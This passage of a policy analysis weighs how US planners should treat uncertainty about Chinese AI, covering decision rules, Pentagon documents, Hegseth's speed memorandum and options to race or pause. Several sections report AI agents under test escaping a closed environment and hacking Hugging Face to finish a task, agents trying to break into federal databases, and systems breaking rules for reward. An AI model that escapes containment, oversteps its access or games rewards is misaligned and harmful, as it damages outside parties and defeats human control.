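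The conflict goes beyond China. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about ways AI could go badly, points out that restricting the best models to government and trusted users guards against some disasters but makes it easier for a few people to accumulate power. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 crisis games run in 2025 and 2026. Players worried that adopting AI fast enough to keep up with China would put so many people out of work that it destabilised the United States, and they found no easy answer. Two-hour games cannot show how likely that is, but it belongs on a planner's list of possible losses from a sprint to adopt AI, and a purely military estimate would leave it out.

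### How bad is "worst"?

A planner also needs a limit on which cases to consider. Otherwise someone can always add a worse one, and under the worst-loss rule that case will determine the plan.

American agencies had this problem between 1946 and 1952. They repeatedly estimated what the Soviet Union could do in a worst-case attack, usually for a date one and a half to two years ahead, and Garthoff notes that the date kept moving further into the future. In December 1950 they wrote that nobody could disregard the possibility that Soviet leaders had already decided on general war. Evidence that could rule this out would have been hard to find in 1950.

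According to Dominitz and Manski, a planner who considers too few possible states of the world shows "incredible certitude", for instance by assuming that China cannot be racing because its officials deny it. They call a planner a nihilist for considering too many and ignoring good evidence against some of them. They advise considering only realistic states, but admit that this mostly leaves planners to argue about what "realistic" means.

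Montgomery and Nelson offer a more definite test, borrowed from historians' thought experiments: rewrite the future as little as possible. Under this test, a scenario should not depend on a sudden technical breakthrough or on an enemy army that adopts AI perfectly. The warning against assuming perfect adoption is very useful for China, given the PLA's difficulties with data and trust, but the warning against assuming breakthroughs has held up poorly. In 2020, their examples of excessive assumptions included machine-learning methods that did not yet exist. A planner who applied that standard strictly might well have rejected a scenario in which anyone could download a Chinese model that turns browser updates into working attacks.

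Their claim about the effect of detail is better supported. People tend to find a scenario more believable as events are added to it, although each added event makes it less likely. Suppose a worst case requires China to build AGI in secret, the PLA to field it within months, the system to work in combat and Chinese leaders to choose war. If each step had an even chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 6 per cent.

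Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, suggests a good limit on the worst case in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. She wants a government council to ask for the most dangerous *plausible* story that the warning signs could support, and to write down the evidence for and against it. Recording the evidence against a worst case makes it much harder to exaggerate.

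### Losing to China or losing control

People who recommend assuming the worst about AI often have different worst cases in mind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race: the rival may win, the race may start a war, or humans may lose control of the AI. They cite the investigations into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 as evidence that AI systems already break rules to get a reward. They also accept a 2023 review's conclusion that the evidence doesn't support extreme confidence either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat.

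The worst-loss rule favours a sprint if the planner assumes the worst about Beijing, but not if the planner assumes the worst about the technology. Suppose a sprint could cause the United States to lose control of its own AI, a loss of 100, while the other options carry no such risk. The sprint's worst loss rises from 40 to 100, so the rule favours the hedge, whose worst loss is 55.

The risk of catastrophe from a sprint also matters under the expected-loss rule. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mathematical model of the contest, assumes that a country that races takes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a sprint has a 15 per cent chance of losing 100 and otherwise brings the losses in the table, its expected loss is 0.85 × 40 + 15 = 49 if China is racing and 0.85 × 30 + 15 = 40.5 if it is not. The sprint then beats the hedge only if *p* is above about 0.84. The 15 per cent is an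 assumption, but a much smaller figure could have the same effect if losing control would be far worse than losing to China. The model allows for that possibility, since losing control could mean the collapse of civilisation.

The same model treats loss of control as a danger to both the developer and its rival. Going slowly would therefore not remove the danger for the United States, because a Chinese developer could still lose control of its AI. If all three options could end in the same catastrophe, they all have the same worst loss, and the worst-loss rule cannot choose between them. The planner then has to judge which option makes the catastrophe least likely, even though the rule was supposed to avoid judgments about probability.

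There is also disagreement over how bad losing to China would be. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could reliably find and destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or stop every missile in a retaliatory strike. The defender could use decoys and move its weapons at random, and the attacker could never fully test its plan. A United States that fell behind would still be too dangerous to invade. If the loss from a measured pace in a race is therefore 60 instead of 100, the hedge beats the measured pace only when *p* is above 0.50.

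Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They add that fear of a disarming strike might make a government quick to shoot in a crisis even if the strike could never work. Both are good points, but they apply at least as strongly to losing control of AI, so they don't justify planning only for a Chinese victory.

### Preparing without predicting

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND make the most direct recent case for planning from bad scenarios. They recall how events overturned the plans of three presidents. George W. Bush wanted to reduce America's commitments abroad before the September 2001 attacks. Barack Obama was pulling out of the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back, and Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Russia so he could focus on China. They argue that officials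 could have foreseen many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take.

They think AI could produce a similar shock within the decade, but do not claim to know what it will be. They want Washington to work out difficult choices beforehand and identify practical steps to take now. "Failing to prepare for these transformations is preparing to fail," Chorev said a year later in RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026).

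Chorev and Predd's examples are all surprises that did happen, so they don't show how much governments have spent preparing for shocks that never came. The argument still strongly supports contingency planning, because a plan kept in reserve costs little and threatens nobody. It gives much less support to a sprint. Officials can prepare for China to announce AGI without acting as if it were certain to happen, and despite their paper's title, Chorev and Predd themselves ask for humility and caution in choosing between AI strategies.

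RAND researchers have turned this attitude into a method called *robust decision making*. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) explains that the method aims to use computers to make better decisions without trying to make better predictions. Analysts simulate how a proposed plan would perform in a very large number of plausible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address them and test it again. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions the US military should buy.

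The table above allows a small version of this. Suppose the planner wants to avoid any loss over 60 and is also unsure whether rushed testing would let through a fault serious enough to cause a loss of 100. Combined with the uncertainty about whether China is racing, that makes four futures. The sprint exceeds the limit in the two with the fault, and the measured pace exceeds it in the two where China is racing. The hedge stays within the limit in all four if its normal testing catches the fault.

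The planner would then look for conditions in which the hedge fails. It would probably fail if China raced in secret and Washington noticed a year too late to catch up. Better intelligence on Chinese data centres would reduce that danger, as would arranging electricity supplies in advance so that American developers could expand quickly. The method is attractive mainly because it finds such improvements, while the three decision rules only choose among existing plans.

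It still relies on judgement, because someone has to decide how large a loss is tolerable and which futures to test, and an official who dislikes the answer can change either. If the planner lowers the limit from 60 to 50, the hedge fails whenever China is racing, and each of the three options then fails in two of the four futures.

Others have reached similar advice without using computers. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, republished by Kritik Bakis, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman say that betting everything on one story about AI is tempting but dangerous, and they consider US choices across eight possible worlds. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something close to the hedge. They would make American AI systems and infrastructure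 more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's military AI, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

### Can planners do without probabilities?

Planners who favour the worst case object, with good reason, that nobody has a reliable probability for what the leaders of a closed state intend, which makes it hard to weigh each case by its probability. Two careful analysts could read the same Chinese plans and budgets, yet one might put *p* at 0.05 and the other at 0.60. Using the table's numbers, the first would recommend a measured pace and the second a sprint. Dominitz and Manski make the same complaint about statisticians who assign probabilities to their assumptions with little credible basis.

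Low probability estimates have also led officials to ignore real dangers. Montgomery and Nelson point out that before September 2001, the FBI and the US aviation authority did not act on warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons, because they considered such a plot highly unlikely. An insurer can cover the loss of one ship with premiums from the others, but a country that loses a war over Taiwan cannot offset that loss, so planners are reasonably reluctant to base war plans on a guess.

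All this is a good reason to distrust a precise *p*, particularly when a decision would be hard to reverse, but a weaker reason to assume that China is racing. On the table's numbers, a planner who prefers the sprint to the hedge without naming a probability is still acting as if *p* were above 0.57. A rough range can also be enough to choose a plan. If the evidence suggests that China is probably not racing, and the planner puts *p* between 0.15 and 0.45, the hedge is best across the whole range. The expected-loss rule fails to settle the choice only when the range crosses one of the thresholds, as 0.3 to 0.7 does, and the regret rule favours the hedge there too.

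The planner's reply is more persuasive for decisions about defending ships. Those decisions depend on whether the PLA is preparing to use AI against American forces, which its doctrine and purchases make much more likely than a state race to AGI. A defence against drones also carries few of the dangers of a sprint to AGI, provided that officers control when it fires. The Navy could reasonably plan close to the worst case for its ships while the government as a whole hedges on AGI.

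## Judging how US defence documents treat Chinese AI

The Navy can cite the PLA's doctrine and purchases to justify planning close to the worst case for its ships. Whether the Pentagon has equally good grounds for the rest of its AI planning depends on what officials have written down. A reader can check any of their documents for answers to the same four questions: what can China do, what does it want, how likely is the danger, and what evidence would change the assessment?

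Two of the main documents are estimates. The Pentagon sent Congress its annual report on the PLA, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, in December 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published their joint survey of threats, the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, in March 2026.

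The other documents mainly give instructions. The National Defense Strategy sets the Pentagon's priorities. Congress used section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 to order a study of AGI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), telling the armed forces to adopt AI faster. An instruction doesn't have to contain an estimate, but the official who issues it should be able to cite one.

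### What Chinese AI can do

The China report contains the most specific public judgement, which is less alarming than the executive summary suggests. In the summary, the Pentagon lists AI among the military technologies that China is developing ever faster. In the chapter on the arms industry, it describes Chinese companies' displays at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, including a model of a two-seat fighter meant to control accompanying drones, and truck-mounted launch pods for drones. It judges the advertised AI features to be either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks. Drones that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

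Hacking was further along, and by 2024 Chinese state-affiliated hackers had used AI to scout networks, refine their commands and help deceive people into letting them in. The Pentagon also judged that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones during 2024. It said that links between civilian and military research give the PLA an "opportunity" to put recent commercial breakthroughs into its systems, which is a weaker claim than saying it has done so. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) covered the narrowing gap but not the modest drones, so a reader who saw only that article would have been more worried than the report justifies.

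The passage on chips is the easiest to check because it contains numbers. The Pentagon concluded that limited access to advanced chips still constrained Chinese AI in 2024, and listed ways around the limits. DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation. Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculation, one company using all 50,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine and a half months, though it would take longer if many of the chips were slower versions.

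Nearly all this evidence stops at the end of 2024, a year before the Pentagon published it. A year's delay matters far more for AI models than for shipyards. A planner who relied on the word "modest" in late 2026 would be using evidence from an airshow held almost two years earlier.

The intelligence agencies' public language is broader. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", noted its use in combat and described China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States. That ranking would hold whether China was three months or three years behind, so a planner would need the measured lags to use it.

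### What China wants

In its China report, the Pentagon says Beijing wants to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation. The report's best-known judgement is narrower. It is that Beijing expects its forces to be capable, by the end of 2027, of winning a war over Taiwan. This judgement concerns the forces China wants by that date and leaves open whether its leaders would use them. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'* (2025) turned it into a warning that China was "gearing up" to fight and win such a war, which sounds much more like a decision to go to war.

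The Pentagon is also less certain in the body of the report than in the summary. In the body, it explains that China conceals information about its 2027 goals and has not revealed important requirements. One goal is "strategic decisive victory", which the Pentagon thinks "likely" requires the PLA to be able to win at an acceptable cost. It adds that the PLA "probably" has in mind a war over Taiwan that involves the United States. Both inferences are reasonable, but an official who reads only the summary will not know that they are inferences.

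Some of the evidence on Taiwan is weak. The Pentagon treats the omission of "peaceful reunification" from China's 2025 government work report as one sign that Beijing wants to compel unification rather than merely deter independence. But it also notes that the phrase had appeared in only one such report in five years, so leaving it out was normal. The growing number of PLA aircraft and ships around the island is much stronger evidence, because China has to pay for their fuel and maintenance and loses goodwill by sending them.

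The report's preface has a softer tone. The Pentagon calls it "logical" for China's military power to grow with its wealth, describes relations as stronger than they have been in many years, and promises to make America's own "peaceful intentions" clear. The previous edition had called China a "pacing challenge". The softer tone doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate, since a government can believe that relations are improving and still prepare for the forces a rival is building, as Kehm's officers learned to do. But the preface is poor evidence about Beijing because it is partly a message to the Chinese government.

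None of this shows whether the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. The report's passages on the AI industry and language models are about drones, hacking, decision-making and propaganda. The intelligence agencies came closer to addressing the question in their 2025 assessment, quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. They wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, which is also the date in China's own 2017 plan. But a country could become the most influential AI power by selling cheap models and factory robots to most of the world, without building AGI first.

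The National Defense Strategy treats China mainly as something to deter. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, listed the strategy's aims as defending the homeland, deterring China in the Indo-Pacific, strengthening alliances and building up the defence industry. The Pentagon's China report bases this policy on a goal from the president's National Security Strategy, under which the United States seeks to deny any country in the region the *ability* to dominate it or its allies. A government with that goal would have to respond to a growing PLA even if it believed all Beijing's statements of peaceful intent.

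### How likely the danger is

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for analysis, defines "almost certainly" as a probability of roughly 95 to 99 per cent and "probably" or "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent. If the Pentagon uses the words in the same way, some of its judgements about AI are fairly precise. It judges that the PLA is almost certainly working to put more AI into its war games. It also thinks China's commercial AI will probably improve the PLA's cyber operations, which on this scale leaves up to a 45 per cent chance that it won't.

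The Pentagon gives no such figure for the most important danger, that China will try to take Taiwan by force. The executive summary lists China's options, "most dangerously" an invasion, missile and air strikes, and possibly a blockade, but doesn't rank them by likelihood or give the chance that Beijing would choose any of them. Smith wanted estimators to make these judgements, and asked for reasons to think each course more or less likely.

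An article in The National Interest (2026) found a similar gap in the intelligence agencies' March assessment. It rated the assessment above the intelligence analysis in the National Defense Strategy, but criticised the agencies for hedging on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. This omission is serious because planners who know which case is most dangerous, but not which is most likely, will tend to plan for the dangerous one.

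### What would change the estimate

The Pentagon updated its view of how the PLA could use language models between editions of its China report, as the technology improved. In the previous edition, quoted by DefenseScoop, it said the models could help the PLA produce convincing fake media, since PLA researchers had complained of too few staff with good foreign languages. In the new edition, it also listed writing code for cyber operations and answering commanders' questions. It did not say in the executive summary what China would have to do, or stop doing, for the next edition to be less alarming.

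In section 1535, Congress asked for a more forward-looking assessment. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Pentagon to set up a committee of its most senior officials by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Among other duties, the committee must "assess the possible technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectories of adversaries", including "any pursuit or development" of AGI.

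Congress asked the committee to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of advanced models, which calls for a judgement about what will probably happen. For adversaries, Congress used the word "possible", so the committee has to consider only what could happen. It could do that by listing frightening scenarios without saying which it thinks are likely. But the phrase "any pursuit" doesn't presume that China is pursuing AGI, so a careful committee could also report that the evidence for a race is weak.

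Congress also left AGI undefined, so the committee will have to choose a definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses a strict one from IBM, under which an AI system must match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed better questions in a March 2026 letter to Hegseth, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked how large the Pentagon thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is, and what it would need to measure the gap more precisely. He also asked whether Chinese leaders want AI that can rapidly improve itself, how well the United States could detect a secret Chinese project, and which signs it should watch, such as electricity use, cooling and the movement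 of chips. Planners could use an answer to the last question to decide what evidence should raise or lower their estimate.

Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know whether the committee has begun work. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had created the committee or that it had met. It also notes that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. Banks had asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, or by early May.

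The deputy secretary must send Congress the committee's findings by 31 January 2027. The law requires a meeting only every three months, so the committee may have met three or four times by then. Basumallik and her co-authors also point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that its busy members may hand the work to subordinates who mainly want to produce an acceptable report. The committee can continue until the end of 2027, but Congress gave it no further tasks for those eleven months.

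### Hegseth's memorandum on speed

The January memorandum is the boldest of these documents and contains the least about China. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" military, and he told his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, *alignment* means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word, and since the sentence appears in a paragraph about the pace of work, he may also have meant agreement among officials. Either way, he was telling the department to accept more errors so that it could move faster.

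Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for use within 30 days of public release, and told buyers to treat this as a primary criterion. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible obstacles includes testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

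The board cannot waive laws, and Congress has passed several that favour more caution. Section 1513 of the same defence act requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI and to weigh the cost of delay against the benefit of reducing risk. In his sentence, Hegseth treats that comparison as already settled. Section 1533 requires a common method for assessing AI models, but not until June 2027. The Pentagon could therefore spend about 17 months adopting new models at Hegseth's pace before it has an agreed way to judge them.

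The rules on autonomous weapons are a harder case. They are in a Pentagon directive, not a statute, and normally require senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before use. The directive already lets the deputy secretary waive this review for an urgent military need. Hegseth doesn't say whether his new board could waive it too. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of any waiver in writing within 30 days and give the reason.

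Hegseth gives no evidence about China in the memorandum and never names the country. He refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy", and asserts that the United States already leads them in bringing AI into its forces. He calls the change in warfare a race, but attributes it to the pace of innovation in American companies. He cites none of the evidence in the Pentagon's China report, released just over two weeks earlier, which covered both the narrowing gap in models and the modest state of Chinese drones.

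He also doesn't say what would lead him to slow down. He ordered officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how many people use it and how it affects missions, but not how often a system fails or exceeds its instructions. If haste caused a growing number of small accidents, the monthly reports he asked for might not show the increase.

### Weighing speed against the incidents of 2026

Hegseth's defenders have a reasonable case. Hegseth told senators that AI helps forces respond faster and that the side that uses it better will have an advantage, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes a stronger claim from Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office runs the board, that "Speed defines victory in the AI era". An old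 model can also be dangerous, because it may be easier for an enemy to hijack, and a network defender with last year's tools may miss a flaw that attackers can find with this year's.

Stanley offered the most evidence. He told Congress that AI systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. This is good evidence that AI can speed up a military operation, but he gave no figure for mistaken strikes, so we learn little about whether the speed led to more mistakes. He also traced the success to seven years of work that began with Project Maven in 2017, in which engineers sat with analysts and studied how they worked. That history supports patient development at least as much as it supports fielding new models within 30 days.

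Stanley's evidence about China is weaker. He cited unnamed experts who estimate that the Chinese state has invested $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI "in recent decades", compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the US. But American AI infrastructure is mostly private, and by his own figures companies spent more than $400 billion on it in 2025. Counting only government money makes China appear to be spending more than the US when it is spending less.

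The earlier estimate of PLA hacking tools gives a rough test of how much it matters how quickly US forces adopt new models. It put those tools 19 months behind the best public American models at the end of 2027 in the central case, and 6 months behind in the high case. The US forces' lead over the PLA is that gap minus the time they take to start using each new model after its release.

| Time from public release to US military use | US lead, central case | US lead, high case |
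|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 16 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | None |
| 12 months | 7 months | 6 months behind |

Hegseth is right that the Pentagon shouldn't use models that are years old. Cutting the delay from a year to three months gains the US nine months, which in the high case determines which side is ahead. Cutting it from three months to one gains only two more, and the Pentagon could spend those two months on testing and stay ahead in both cases. The calculation covers only hacking and leaves out secret models and the time soldiers need to learn a new tool, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing years of paperwork. Stanley reports that his office has removed some of that paperwork, awarding certain contracts in as little as 45 days.

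The dangers of haste became clearer in July 2026, six months after Hegseth signed the memorandum. While OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian article that draws on Politico, says the agents used what they found there to complete a task they could not otherwise solve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that agents have also tried to hack into federal databases.

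These incidents are imperfect evidence about the Pentagon. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to their assignment, and nobody has published how many similar tests passed without trouble. For both reasons, the incidents can't be used to calculate an accident rate for military AI. They do show that "imperfect alignment" can mean an attack on an outside organisation, which is far worse than a wrong answer from a chatbot. They also happened at a company that had built the agents and was supposed to be containing them, and a military unit that received a model within 30 days of its release would know much less about it than that company did.

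By May 2026 the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform already had more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 deployed agents, while Stanley reported training for just over 30,000 people, about one user in forty. Many of the agents probably do harmless work, such as searching the legal code. But one of Hegseth's priority projects would use agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent that exceeds its authority in that work could kill people or start a fight that nobody ordered.

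Officials kept arguing for speed after the incidents. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race the United States cannot lose, according to Népszava. Scott Kupor, vice chair of a new White House task force on AI, argued that adversaries would not slow down if Americans did, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. His argument is about developing AI and doesn't explain why the Pentagon should test it less before using it. Kupor also wants the government to check companies' safety claims independently, which will take time. Michael, whose office removes barriers at the Pentagon, also helps lead the task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

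Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that an out-of-control AI threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organisation. He thinks the Pentagon can be very good at assessing risk but has so far avoided assessing this one. Hegseth was wrong to make one judgement for all uses of AI. His claim may well be true for a tool that summarises documents or finds flaws in the Pentagon's own code, but Blumenthal has the better argument where agents can reach weapons or outside networks.

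### What outsiders cannot judge

Congress receives a classified version of the China report, and the public gets an unclassified summary, according to The Edge Singapore (2025). The classified version may well give the probability of an invasion, or more recent evidence on the PLA's AI. Hegseth's memorandum also has a classified annex. He describes it as covering special initiatives, so it may contain no estimate of China, but an outsider can't rule out that he had strong secret evidence for hurrying. Most of the officials who have to carry out the memorandum probably haven't seen any such evidence either.

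War plans are also secret, so outsiders can't tell which planning case the Pentagon has chosen. Its officers might be planning for a sudden invasion supported by excellent Chinese AI while the published report calls that AI modest, or they might have dismissed the invasion as unlikely. Even the CIA's estimators had this difficulty in Smith's day.

Public documents have their own bias because officials write them for Congress, which controls the budget, and for Beijing, which reads them closely. The steering committee's report could be more useful than most because Congress allowed it a classified annex but ordered the Pentagon to publish the rest. Outsiders should be able to see whether the committee explains which of China's "possible" trajectories it considers likely, and why.

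## Deciding whether to race, slow down, restrict chips or intervene

The Pentagon's steering committee has until January 2027 to report, but officials can't put off every decision about Chinese AI until then. They have to decide whether to fund a race to AGI, whether to slow American development, how tightly to restrict chips and model copying, and whether to prepare to stop a Chinese project by sabotage or force. A mistake about China would waste money under some of these policies and could start a war under the last.

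### A state-backed race

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Congress would fund it and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, requiring suppliers to fill the project's orders ahead of others.

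The proposal assumes that China is racing, or could start without Washington noticing. Little of the Commission's own evidence supports this. Its chapter on emerging technology put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the best processors, and a remark by Alibaba's chairman that Chinese AI firms trailed by at least two years. It also described a rule that makes Chinese companies test their chatbots for politically safe answers on at least 20,000 questions, an unusual burden for a government to impose if it is in a hurry.

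Journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the recommendation on the day it came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he counted only a handful of mentions of AGI in the Commission's 793-page annual report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He found nothing to support commissioner Jacob Helberg's claim that "China is racing towards AGI". He also noted that the Commission defined AGI both as AI that equals humans and as AI that surpasses the best of them, which left it unclear when the project would be complete.

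Lovely compares the episode to the missile gap. The comparison is fair as an example of how widely a poorly supported claim can spread, but satellite photographs eventually showed how many missiles the Soviets had, and they can't show what Chinese leaders want. Lovely himself doesn't claim that China is not racing.

Others have offered better evidence than the Commission did. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from a policy group linked to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, named two Beijing institutes that work on AGI and noted that the United States had no national programme with that name. CSET took DeepSeek's success as confirmation of a race, although a private company's success is weak evidence of what the state wants. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, however, found little sign of an AGI effort directed from the top. He also acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence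 sector, as the LessWrong post *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* points out.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the project, defended it without claiming to have secret evidence. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't rely on intelligence agencies to tell them that China was further ahead than they had thought. This is the best reply to Lovely, because American agencies missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme for years, and a crash project that began after China succeeded would be too late. But Kuiken's rule would justify the project however far behind China was, because no evidence could show that a surprise was impossible.

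If the United States races when China isn't racing, it would spend public money and cut its testing short unnecessarily, and it might persuade Beijing to start. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment Lovely reprinted, suggests that the United States might get AGI a year or two before China, and that Chinese leaders would then declare an emergency and build their own. Washington could attack the Chinese programme, sell China a licence or enjoy a year of rapid growth, but Gwern doubts that anyone calling for a race has decided which. He adds that the original Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious rival project, and that the American bomb made other countries want one.

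If China is racing, American companies are already competing with it. Chan (2026) told the House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years. A government project would have trouble adding much to that spending, but it could do more about security and about electricity, which companies can't easily arrange by themselves.

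A national AI project could fail most badly on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built with today's parts could contain hidden Chinese sabotage, and that AI companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A race would achieve very little if China could steal the result, though the paper doesn't treat these security problems as a reason to give up on the project.

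Congress could instead choose a version of the hedge by passing the contracting authority now, paying for security and power supplies, and holding back the rest of the money until evidence of a Chinese project appeared. That would address most of Kuiken's worry about a slow start, and it would cost far less if he turned out to be wrong.

### Slowing down

Calls for a slower pace grew in 2026. Employees of AI companies signed a letter in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. President Trump replied that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had said in July that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". Greminger (2026), in *America and China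 can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes the July remark and argues that treating AI as a contest with one winner is dangerous when the technology carries extreme risks for everyone.

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would not stop. It probably would not if only the United States paused, but how much that matters depends on how long the pause lasts and how much Chinese developers rely on American work.

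If China is *L* months behind and American developers stop for *P* months, the American lead afterwards is *L* − *rP* months, where *r* is how many months' worth of their usual progress Chinese developers make in each month of the pause. The value of *r* is 1 if Chinese developers need nothing from the Americans, and it falls the more they depend on American models and ideas. The table uses the central estimate of *L*, which is seven months.

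| Length of pause | Lead if China is independent (*r* = 1) | Lead if partly dependent (*r* = 0.5) | Lead if heavily dependent (*r* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 6.25 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 12 months | 5 months behind | 1 month | 4 months |
| 24 months | 17 months behind | 5 months behind | 1 month |

The United States loses its lead once the pause lasts *L* ÷ *r*, which is seven months for an independent China and 28 for a heavily dependent one. A cautious planner would also use the shortest lag in the range. If China is only four months behind and independent, a six-month pause would leave the United States two months behind.

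In practice, *r* would change during the pause. Chinese developers could keep copying the American models already on sale, so they might close the gap at nearly full speed and slow down only after catching up, when they had no better models to copy. If they took seven months to catch up and then advanced at a quarter of their usual speed, they would be 1.25 months ahead at the end of a 12-month pause. China's dependence on American models therefore does more to keep the United States from falling far behind than to preserve its lead.

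The evidence suggests that Chinese developers are fairly independent. Chan thinks copying can improve a model only to a limited extent, and he credits Chinese laboratories with real inventions, including methods that greatly reduce the computing power a model uses. But Gwern cites the physicist Steve Hsu, a long-standing believer in Chinese science, who returned from China in 2024 and reported that people there were content to let Americans take the risks and to catch up with them later. If Hsu was right, an American pause would remove much of what Chinese developers were planning to follow. However, his impressions are two years old and come from conversations.

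Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States can adopt safety measures without losing the race because it has about ten times as much computing power as China. That advantage is real and would help American developers speed up again after a pause. But it is a poor guide to how many months they can spare, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having less computing power.

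The argument is stronger for measures short of a pause. If American developers worked at 80 per cent of their usual speed while Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the lead would shrink by a fifth of a month each month, so a seven-month lead would last almost three years. Adding two months of testing before each release would reduce the lead even less, because developers could start the next model while evaluators tested the last one. The total delay would then stay at two months instead of growing with each release.

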